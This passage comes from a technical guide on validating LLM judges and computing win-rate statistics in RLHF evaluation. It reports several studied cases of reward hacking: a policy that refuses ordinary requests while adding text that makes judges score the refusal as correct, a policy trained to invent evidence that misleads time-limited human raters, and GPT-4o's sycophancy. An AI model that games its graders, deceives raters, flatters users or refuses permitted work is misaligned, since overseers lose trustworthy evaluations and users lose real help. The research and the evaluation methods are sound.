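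The simulated raters were good at ranking training methods, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with that of human raters. But they were much worse at measuring how much a policy trained on their own preferences had improved. All the policies in this table started from the same supervised model, and people compared the policies' answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Policy | Win rate with human raters |
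|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO on simulated preferences | 43% |
| PPO on preferences from a single GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| PPO on human preferences | 55% |

Training with PPO on the simulated raters' preferences raised the win rate from 37% to 47% when those raters judged it, but human raters saw no improvement. The noise that Dubois and colleagues added probably explains part of the shortfall, because the policy trained on one consistent GPT-4 judge did better.

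A judge can agree with people on typical pairs and still miss a decline in human win rates. The GPT-4 judge agreed with people about as often as the simulated raters did, but when it supplied both the training preferences and the evaluation, its win rates showed no overoptimization. When people supplied both, win rates rose and then fell. A developer who relied on the GPT-4 judge would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

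### How well newer judges agree with people

The judges in AlpacaFarm date from 2023. When the question is narrow, newer judges can agree with people nearly as often as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a judge model decided whether answers violated specific rubric items. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement among people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human annotators on 1,994 items and classed 27 as performing at human level.

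*Judge's Verdict* also shows why correlation is a poor test of a judge. Thirty-six of the models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 passed the second test, which used Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score.

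Agreement is lower on open-ended preferences. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had three experts assess each of 100 samples in an evaluation of a policy trained with rubric rewards. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority on 75.3% of overall preferences, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed on 73.9%, but its kappa was only 0.27. A majority vote of three judges agreed less often than either model, at 69.2%.

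A judge can also fail badly on a task that people find easy. *PROBE* (2026) used a judge to help decide whether AI agents had broken written policies, and the judge's verdicts contributed to the training reward. Two of the researchers later labelled about 200 cases and agreed with each other almost perfectly. They found violations in 20% of the cases, while the judge had reported them in 77%. The judge missed only 4 real violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about three of every four violations it reported were wrong.

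A judge can agree with people on a high percentage of answers and still be useless if nearly all the answers deserve the same label. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 105 answers from five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The two agreed for 102 answers on whether the description was faithful. But the judge had called every answer faithful, including the three that people found inaccurate. Its kappa is 0, because a program that always printed "faithful" would have agreed just as often. A validation report should therefore give the full table of agreements and disagreements along with the percentage.

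Training a judge on human preferences for the task may help more than adding judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a paper on advertising in chatbot answers, found that one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences was more accurate than a majority vote of eight general-purpose judges. But a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward model may learn the same errors, so the developer should train it on separate data, ideally from different raters.

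### Errors that references share

Panels of judges are less informative than their size suggests, because the members often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten judges with trusted labels. The ten consisted of five open-weight models with two prompts each. For each pair of judges, the researchers measured how strongly their errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 means that the two always err together. The average was 0.21. They converted this into an effective number of judges,

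n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges the formula gives about 3.5, so averaging their votes removes only as much random error as averaging 3.5 independent judges would. On one type of question, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 28% of panels where a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

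The problem was worse among the strongest judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as strongly correlated between frontier judges from different companies as they were among Gemini models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities improve. Using a judge from another family is a sensible precaution, but that judge may still make similar mistakes.

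Mixing strong and weak judges gives more variety. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. The mixed panel may be the better choice for detecting exploitation, because a strategy that fools one kind of judge is less likely to fool the other. Hossain and colleagues used fixed datasets, so they did not test this on a policy in training.

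A reference is most misleading when it shares errors with the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially models from their own company or family. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the policy, it marks that answer correct. The paper recommends measuring the error separately for each pair of judge and model.

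Wang and colleagues tested whether a reward model is also easier to exploit when it and the policy come from the same model family. Proxy reward models rated answers from policies in their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but reinforcement learning did not noticeably widen this advantage. If the same holds for a reference judge, the bias largely cancels when a developer compares checkpoints of one run, but not when a Qwen-based judge compares a run that started from Qwen with one that started from Llama.

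*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides the clearest example of shared error. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its labels. The smaller judges then provided the reward. Some of them learned to output only a score. Policies trained against these judges eventually earned nearly perfect rewards while their gold scores fell, which revealed the exploitation. Other small judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained against those judges kept improving on both the training score and the gold score.

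The gold score rose without the answers improving. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these policies and found it refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions did not solve the problem. The policy also did well on a separate benchmark with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 preferred its creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Three scores had risen even though no user would have wanted the answers. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are OpenAI models, so a judge from another company might have been less likely to reward these answers.

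A larger panel would not necessarily have helped. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an ensemble cannot by itself detect an error that all its members share. Someone has to bring in outside information, for example by reading the answers or checking them against known facts.

### Measuring agreement on late answers

Developers often validate a judge once, on pairs of ordinary answers, and then use it for the whole run. But training shifts the policy's answers toward whatever the proxy rewards. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of ordinary answers but on only 20% of answers that use a certain trick. If the starting policy uses the trick in 2% of its answers, overall agreement is about 84%. If a late checkpoint uses it in half of its answers, the same judge's agreement falls to about 53%.

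A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers can be a poor predictor of how policies trained against it will perform. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge, only one of which learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The two had almost the same agreement with the gold judge, 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Policies trained against the version that imitated the reasoning earned high gold scores, while policies trained against the other version exploited it and lost gold score.

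Accuracy can also fall because better answers are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on three sets of human comparisons. It agreed with people on 74% of pairs from the initial model, 70% of pairs from a model that used best-of-n sampling, and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model's training data included all three sources, so unfamiliar answers are unlikely to fully explain the drop.

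Retraining a reward model on the policy's newer answers may restore some accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) did this without new human labels, then trained the policy again. The resulting policy's human win rate was 57.4%, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. This is weak evidence, since the 55.1% came from AlpacaFarm's earlier evaluation and had a standard error of 1.7 points.

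Judges don't always agree less with humans after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared judges with human annotations on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. Agreement rose for most of the judges, and the judge used for training and evaluation reached 95% on the later answers. These were factual questions, for which a judge mainly has to recognise a correct answer, and the trained models gave more definite answers that were easier to mark. A policy trained to write essays or give advice has many more ways to make its answers look better without improving them. It is useful to sample answers from both stages, as *Beyond Reasoning* did, because agreement could have risen or fallen.

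The people who check the judge should rate answers blind. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 answers from 11 models without seeing the model, the training step or the judge's score. On Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, the judge scored 0.786 and a held-out human scored 0.807. The judge tended to rate some kinds of answer as less harmful than people did, so the researchers used its scores to follow changes during training and did not rely on their absolute level. This is reasonable only if the judge's bias stays about the same across checkpoints, which a sample covering many steps helps to check.

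The direction of the disagreements matters as much as their number. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 40 of 200 pairs. If it favours the policy in 20 of them and the opponent in the other 20, the errors cancel in the win rate. If it favours the policy in all 40, the judge's win rate is 20 points too high. A developer can correct the win rate for such errors with enough human labels, but those labels have to be on outputs from the checkpoints being evaluated.

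### When human raters approve wrong answers

Human raters make mistakes too, and training can make their mistakes more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared what people approved with what was correct on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

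Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the right answers to the reading questions. A program counted as correct if it passed every test, and problems had an average of 34 tests each. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more when they were right.

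The researchers trained policies on the reading task with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
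|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong answers were. A chart of proxy score against human approval would have shown both rising, which normally means the policy is improving.

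Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result. On the reading task, the trained policy had become better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the raters wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3%, but only the starting policy's program failed a rater's test.

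Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would have produced these policies. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. The policy saw only a short extract, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to work out the answer. Because the policy had no way to learn which answers were right, it could improve only by becoming more persuasive. The original researchers told the critics that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also work with incomplete information, but their paper does not mention the restriction.

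Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward hacking did not return. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters.

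The criticism weakens the case that normal RLHF misleads people this often, but the raters, with only a few minutes, still approved far more wrong answers from a policy that had learned to be persuasive. A developer who relies on quick ratings would have no way of noticing this.

### What OpenAI's user trial missed

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows the same weakness in a widely used product. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

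The favourable results of OpenAI's user trial came from thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model, so the trial was not an independent reference for the training reward. If users tend to reward agreement in the moment, that tendency would have raised both the training reward and the trial results.

The expert testers who had doubts about the update had no specific instructions to look for sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between a few subjective warnings and favourable user metrics, and it launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good.

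### Making human ratings more reliable

Experts can notice errors that other raters miss, but they can still be persuaded. The students in the programming experiment had experience with the language, yet training the model still raised their error rate. Experts and crowdworkers may also have different preferences. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. A developer who replaces crowdworkers with experts partway through a project changes the reference and should have both groups rate some of the same pairs.

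More time should help when the evidence is available but takes a while to read. The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. The groups who set the correct answers had no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits, so we don't know how much extra time would have reduced the errors. A developer can find out by giving a sample of answers from late in the run to two groups of raters, one with the usual limit and one without. If the win rate is lower in the untimed group, the timed ratings were too generous.

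A developer can use checkable tasks to measure the raters as well as the policy. If one prompt in ten has a known answer, the developer can calculate how often raters approve wrong answers at each checkpoint. The raters should not know which prompts these are, and the policy must not have trained on the tests. This works for arithmetic, programs and questions about a supplied document. It is much less informative for eulogies or advice on a quarrel, which have no answer key.

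Delayed ratings are collected after people have acted on an answer or had time to reconsider it. A user might like a flattering assessment of a business plan today and resent it a month later. In its original statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. This is the company's diagnosis of one failure. The statement doesn't compare immediate ratings with delayed ones, so it is uncertain how much delaying them would help. Delayed ratings also arrive too late to guide a run in progress, and people who stopped using the product may never reply.

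### Combining cheap and expensive references

Cheap references can cover every checkpoint, which human raters usually can't. Suppose a developer has twelve runs with 50 checkpoints each and wants 200 comparisons per checkpoint. Human ratings of every checkpoint would take 120,000 comparisons, or about $36,000 at the 30 cents each that Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023. Rating only four checkpoints per run would take 9,600 comparisons and cost about $2,900. Careful raters cost more. Wen and colleagues paid up to $3 for each reading answer and up to $9 for each program.

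A workable procedure is:

1. Before training, set aside some preference data for a held-out reward model. Choose a gold reward model and a judge that will play no part in training, and record their exact versions.
2. Check all three against human choices on a few hundred pairs of answers from the starting policy. Keep the full table of agreements and disagreements.
3. At every evaluation, score the saved answers with the held-out and gold reward models. At every fourth or fifth, have the judge compare the policy's answers with the fixed opponent's. Show it each pair in both orders, since some judges favour whichever answer comes first.
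4. Send people the answers from the starting policy, from the checkpoint where the cheap references peak and from the last checkpoint. Add at least one checkpoint chosen at random from the second half of the run.
5. Hide the run, the step and all scores from the raters. Include some prompts with known answers, and have two or more people rate part of the sample so that their agreement with one another is known.
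6. Ask someone who knows the subject to read about 100 answers from the last checkpoint without a time limit and describe anything odd, even if it is not on a checklist.
7. Measure the judge's agreement with people separately at each of these checkpoints. If it drops, or if the disagreements increasingly favour the policy, collect more human ratings around that point and stop relying on the judge's uncorrected win rates there.

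Human raters should evaluate the last checkpoint even if its scores on every automated reference are still rising. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the training judge, the gold judge and an outside benchmark all gave high scores to a policy that was refusing ordinary requests, so a developer who used human raters only when the automated references disagreed would not have used them.

If human raters and the cheap references disagree, the developer should read the answers before deciding which to believe. The raters may have noticed a fault that the models missed, or they may have preferred a persuasive wrong answer that a judge with access to the source document marked down. Prompts with known answers can often show which is right. Where no answer key exists, the best available check is a second group of raters with more time.

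## Estimating win rates with known error

Every win rate comes from a limited number of comparisons, so other prompts or raters would have given a slightly different figure. Suppose run A wins 55% of its comparisons with a fixed opponent and run B wins 52%. Before choosing A, a developer needs to know how easily chance could produce a 3-point gap, and whether a judge's mistakes could have produced it.

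### Collecting the comparisons

The developer should settle these steps before seeing any results:

1. Draw the prompts at random from the kind that users will send, and keep them out of training.
2. Choose an opponent and save its answer to each prompt, so that every checkpoint faces the same answers.
3. Sample the policy's answers with the settings planned for real use.
4. Hide which system wrote each answer, and randomise which answer comes first.
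5. If a model judges, have it judge every pair in both orders.
6. Decide how ties will count.
7. Average the results, before any adjustment for answer length, and compute an interval.

Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the policy being tested. In one of his examples, a true/false test, lowering the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

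Judging both orders works because a judge's preference for the first answer helps the policy in one order and hurts it in the other. *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical model of human and machine judgements, represents this preference as a term that changes sign when the answers swap places. The two verdicts still count as one comparison. If they conflict, the developer can score that comparison as a tie.

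Win rates can depend heavily on how ties are counted. Suppose that out of 500 pairs the policy wins 230 in both orders, loses 180 in both and ties the other 90 by winning in only one order. Its win rate is 55% if a tie counts as half a win, 56% if the developer drops ties and 46% if ties count as losses. Counting a tie as half a win is usually best, because 50% then means that wins equal losses and every prompt stays in the sample. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) drops ties, which reduced a collection of about 55,000 human comparisons to 39,716. If two checkpoints tie on different prompts, dropping ties also means that their win rates are based on different sets of prompts.

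### The error of one win rate

For n independent comparisons without ties, a win rate p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 500 comparisons at a 55% win rate, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 50.6% to 59.4%, so 500 comparisons are barely enough to show that this policy beats its opponent. If ties count as half a win, the formula overstates the error. Dividing the standard deviation of the individual scores by √n avoids this and gives 2.0 points in the example with 90 ties.

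The simple interval breaks down when there are few comparisons or the win rate is near 0% or 100%. For 19 wins out of 20, it runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

The Wilson interval for the same result is 76% to 99%. Raychev and colleagues used this method when they asked a second judge to compare policies trained with two kinds of reward model. One kind won 42 of 80 comparisons, with an interval of 41.7% to 63.1%. Because that range includes 50%, the result doesn't establish which kind was better.

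### Telling two runs apart

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 55% and 52%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each run has its own independent comparisons, the number needed per run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.55 × 0.45 + 0.52 × 0.48] / 0.03² ≈ 4,300

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. Doubling the gap cuts the number of comparisons needed to roughly a quarter, so distinguishing 55% from 49% takes about 1,100 per run. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm's test set from 805 instructions, enough to detect a gap of about 7 points by the same calculation.

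Judging both runs on the same prompts reduces the number. Some prompts are easy to win for almost any policy, and others are hard. With separate prompts, one run may draw more of the easy ones, but with shared prompts this luck largely cancels. Miller's paired formula uses the difference in score on each prompt:

SE = √(Var(s_A − s_B)/n), where Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B)

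Without ties, the variance equals the share of prompts on which only one run wins, minus the square of the gap. Suppose A alone wins on 14% of prompts and B alone wins on 11%. The variance is 0.25 − 0.0009, or about 0.249. This is about half the independent design's variance of 0.497, so about 2,200 prompts are enough.

A saving of this size is typical of tests with right and wrong answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance was usually close to the variance of a single model's score. It is unknown whether this holds for preference judgements, so developers should calculate the variance from their own results.

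Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, because part of the noise comes from which answer the policy happens to write. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Each additional answer helps less, because more answers cannot reduce the noise from the choice of prompts.

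That remaining noise does not show up in a training curve, since every checkpoint answers the same prompts. One run's curve can stay above another's throughout training because the prompts happen to suit it. Wang gives an example of two runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems. One run was ahead throughout, but a paired test at one checkpoint put its lead at only 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence. This averaging suits runs that change slowly, but it could obscure a sudden fall in quality.

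### Several answers to one prompt

Four answers to each of 500 prompts give 2,000 comparisons, but these are not independent, because a policy that handles a prompt badly once will probably do so again. With k answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if the comparisons were independent. For a win rate of 55% and ρ = 0.4, this raises the standard error from 1.1 points to about 1.65.

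The easiest remedy is to average the results for each prompt first, then compute the standard error from the 500 averages. The developer should also treat translations or rewordings of one prompt as a single cluster, because they cause the same problem. On one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

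Judgments can also cluster by rater. If one person judges 200 of the 500 pairs, that person's tastes affect all 200. Spreading each checkpoint's answers across many raters, and giving each rater answers from every run, keeps an unusual rater from skewing the comparison towards one run.

### Why prompts say nothing about retraining

An interval over prompts describes one checkpoint. If A's interval lies wholly above B's, A's checkpoint is probably better than B's on prompts of this kind. This doesn't show that A's training settings are better, because the same settings with another seed would have produced a different checkpoint.

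*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a single run can mislead. It trained policies with two reward objectives, with three seeds each, and measured how strongly each policy's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Every run gave a statistically significant result on its own, but for one objective the three effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the sign depended on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three seeds of one fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model differed in accuracy by up to 7.7 points, more than any change to the data or training recipe had produced.

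To compare settings, the developer should treat each run's win rate as a single observation. Suppose the true win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each of two settings has four runs. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2.1 points, however many prompts each run answers. Four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval should use the t distribution, which widens it to about 5 points either way.

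A lead can be uncertain even when it appears in every comparison. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a vision-language model from two different starting policies, with three seeds each. One starting policy led every time, with an average accuracy of 69.58% and a standard deviation of 0.19 points, against 67.47% and 1.08 points for the other. Allowing for the different spreads, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 4.7 points, which includes zero.

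### Fixed opponents, direct matches and Elo ratings

With a fixed opponent, twelve runs need twelve sets of comparisons, and a new run needs only one more. Direct matches are more efficient for separating two runs. If A and B win 55% and 52% of the time against the opponent, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that A beats B 53% of the time. Telling 53% from 50% takes about 2,200 comparisons in all, while the paired design takes 2,200 for each run. But twelve runs form 66 pairs, which is too many to compare directly on most rating budgets.

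Elo ratings summarise a set of matches in which not everyone has to play everyone else equally often. The predicted chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different unit. A difference of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale equals about 174 Elo points. With a gap of 35 Elo points, the higher-rated model has a 55% chance of winning. That chance rises to 64% at 100 points, 76% at 200 and 91% at 400.

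A program fits the ratings by finding the values that make the recorded results most probable, with one rating fixed because only differences between ratings affect the predictions. At the best fit, each contestant's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 matches. The fit puts A 47 points above B and B 47 above C, which predicts 57 wins for A over B, 57 for B over C, and 63 for A over C. No set of ratings can reproduce all three results, because ratings that match the first two imply that A should beat C 69% of the time. Anyone choosing between A and C should therefore also look at their direct matches.

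Ratings from two evaluators are on different scales, even when the evaluators have the same tastes. Suppose one judge prefers checkpoint X to checkpoint Y in 75% of comparisons. A second judge has the same preferences but chooses at random half the time, so it picks X in 62.5%. X leads by 191 Elo points under the first judge and 89 under the second. Each scale's zero point is also arbitrary, so subtracting one evaluator's rating from the other's is meaningless.

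The developer can compare rating gaps by converting them to win probabilities. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the policy's rating under the training judge rose from 1,808 at step 320 to 1,972 at step 460, while its rating under the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 502. The formula predicts that the later checkpoint would beat the earlier one in 72% of matches under the training judge but only 15% under the gold evaluator.

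Raychev and colleagues computed intervals for the gaps between ratings by resampling the recorded matches 200 times and refitting the ratings each time. Like intervals over prompts, these intervals leave out variation between seeds.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge model's errors shift the win rate as well as adding noise. Suppose the judge is right 85% of the time, both when people would prefer the policy's answer and when they would prefer the opponent's. If the policy's true win rate is w, the judge reports a win in 85% of the true wins and in 15% of the true losses:

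observed rate = 0.85w + 0.15(1 − w) = 0.15 + 0.70w

A true 60% therefore appears as 57%. Rearranging the equation gives w = (observed rate − 0.15)/0.70, which turns 57% back into 60%.

The judge may be better at recognising wins than losses. If it is right about a share q₁ of the true wins and q₀ of the true losses, the correction becomes

w = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula for screening tests since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to judge models, with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. For six models, the correction brought the average bias in the win rate close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained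 the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

The correction cannot recover information lost to the judge's errors. This judge shrinks a true gap of 3 points to 2.1, so detecting it takes about 8,900 independent comparisons per run instead of 4,300. The interval also has to account for clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounted for clustering by resampling whole papers, which were its clusters, and for uncertainty in the error rates by drawing new rates each time.

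### When a run has learned to please the judge

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on every run. Suppose run A has a true win rate of 60% and run B has one of 50%. The judge is 85% accurate on A, but B's model has learned a style that the judge favors, so the judge approves 40% of B's losing answers instead of 15%.

| | True rate | Judge's raw rate | Corrected with A's error rates |
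|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| Run B | 50% | 62.5% | 68% |

The correction has increased B's false lead from 5.5 points to 8.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind. He compared two fixed models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates increased this apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

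Fiedler recommends calculating q₀ + q₁ − 1 separately for each model. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. On the biology questions it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, a clear sign that the two models should not share error rates. On mathematics questions the two values were not significantly different, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a gap of 8.9 points between models that were practically equal. Shared error rates can therefore mislead even when the models pass this check, especially when two runs are close.

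Lee and colleagues favour the correction because it stays unbiased when the labelled sample has a different win rate from the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Reinforcement learning against a similar judge is likely to change those rates, so the human labels have to come from each checkpoint's own comparisons. Other methods use such labels more efficiently.

### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

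Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error on pairs that people have also rated, then subtracts it from the judge's win rate on a much larger set. Suppose the judge gives a win rate of 57% on 2,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs from the same checkpoint, the judge gives 56% and people give 59%. The judge's win rate is 3 points too low on those 200 pairs, so the combined estimate is 60%.

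A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

estimate = human rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on labelled pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. In this example, if the judge is 85% accurate, the best λ is about 0.62 and the estimate is 59.6%. The table gives the standard errors for a true win rate of 60%, calculated with the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and the ordinary formula for a proportion.

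| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 1.1 points, with a bias of −3 points |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 3.5 points |
| Correction with estimated error rates | 3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.9 points |
| PPI++ | 2.6 points |

With PPI++, the 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 355 would alone, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a worse estimate than the 200 labels alone. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for the correction to beat human labels alone. Near a win rate of 50%, the condition requires the judge's accuracy to exceed about 85.4%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met it.

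Weak judges add little under any method. If the win rate is near 50% and the judge has the same accuracy a whichever response people prefer, even unlimited judge verdicts can reduce the variance by at most a fraction (2a − 1)². The limit is 49% for an accuracy of 85% but only 13% for 68%, the rate at which the judge in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* agreed with people. That paper trains a classifier to find comparisons where the judge is likely to agree with people, and uses the judge's verdicts there.

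Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals of 23 to 26 points by the simple formula, so the judges seem to have added no precision. The judges' raw win rates were worse, because in several cases their intervals never contained the true value.

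Most of these methods assume that the choice of pairs to label does not depend on earlier results. A developer who collects extra human ratings for checkpoints that look suspicious breaks this assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next.

### Picking the best of many checkpoints

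The highest measured win rate in a run probably overstates that checkpoint's true win rate. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true win rate of 55% and each measured on 500 independent comparisons. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top checkpoint will appear to win about 59% of the time, although it is no better than the others. Using the same prompts for all 20 checkpoints correlates their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum falls to about 58%.

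The inflation remains when the checkpoints really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured win rates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is 1.87 for 20 candidates. If the true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and the measurement error is 2.2 points, the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate appears 5.6 points above average but is really about 2.5 points above. Choosing it is still worthwhile, but its measured win rate is about 3 points too high.

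To correct the inflated win rate, the developer can pick a checkpoint using the first set of prompts and report only its win rate on a new set. In the first example, this second win rate averages 55%, with the usual standard error of 2.2 points. If new prompts are scarce, the developer can split the existing ones at random, choose a checkpoint on one half and report its win rate on the other. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluates the chosen checkpoint on both halves, and the difference between the two gains shows how much the selection inflated the result.

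Searching many pairs of runs for a significant difference can also produce false positives. If twelve runs are equally good, about three of their 66 pairs will, on average, differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, adjusts for this across every pair, including those the developer does not plan to report.

New prompts remove only the inflation due to chance. A judge model that chose the checkpoint for a style it overrates will overrate that style on the new prompts too, so people should rate at least some of the new responses.

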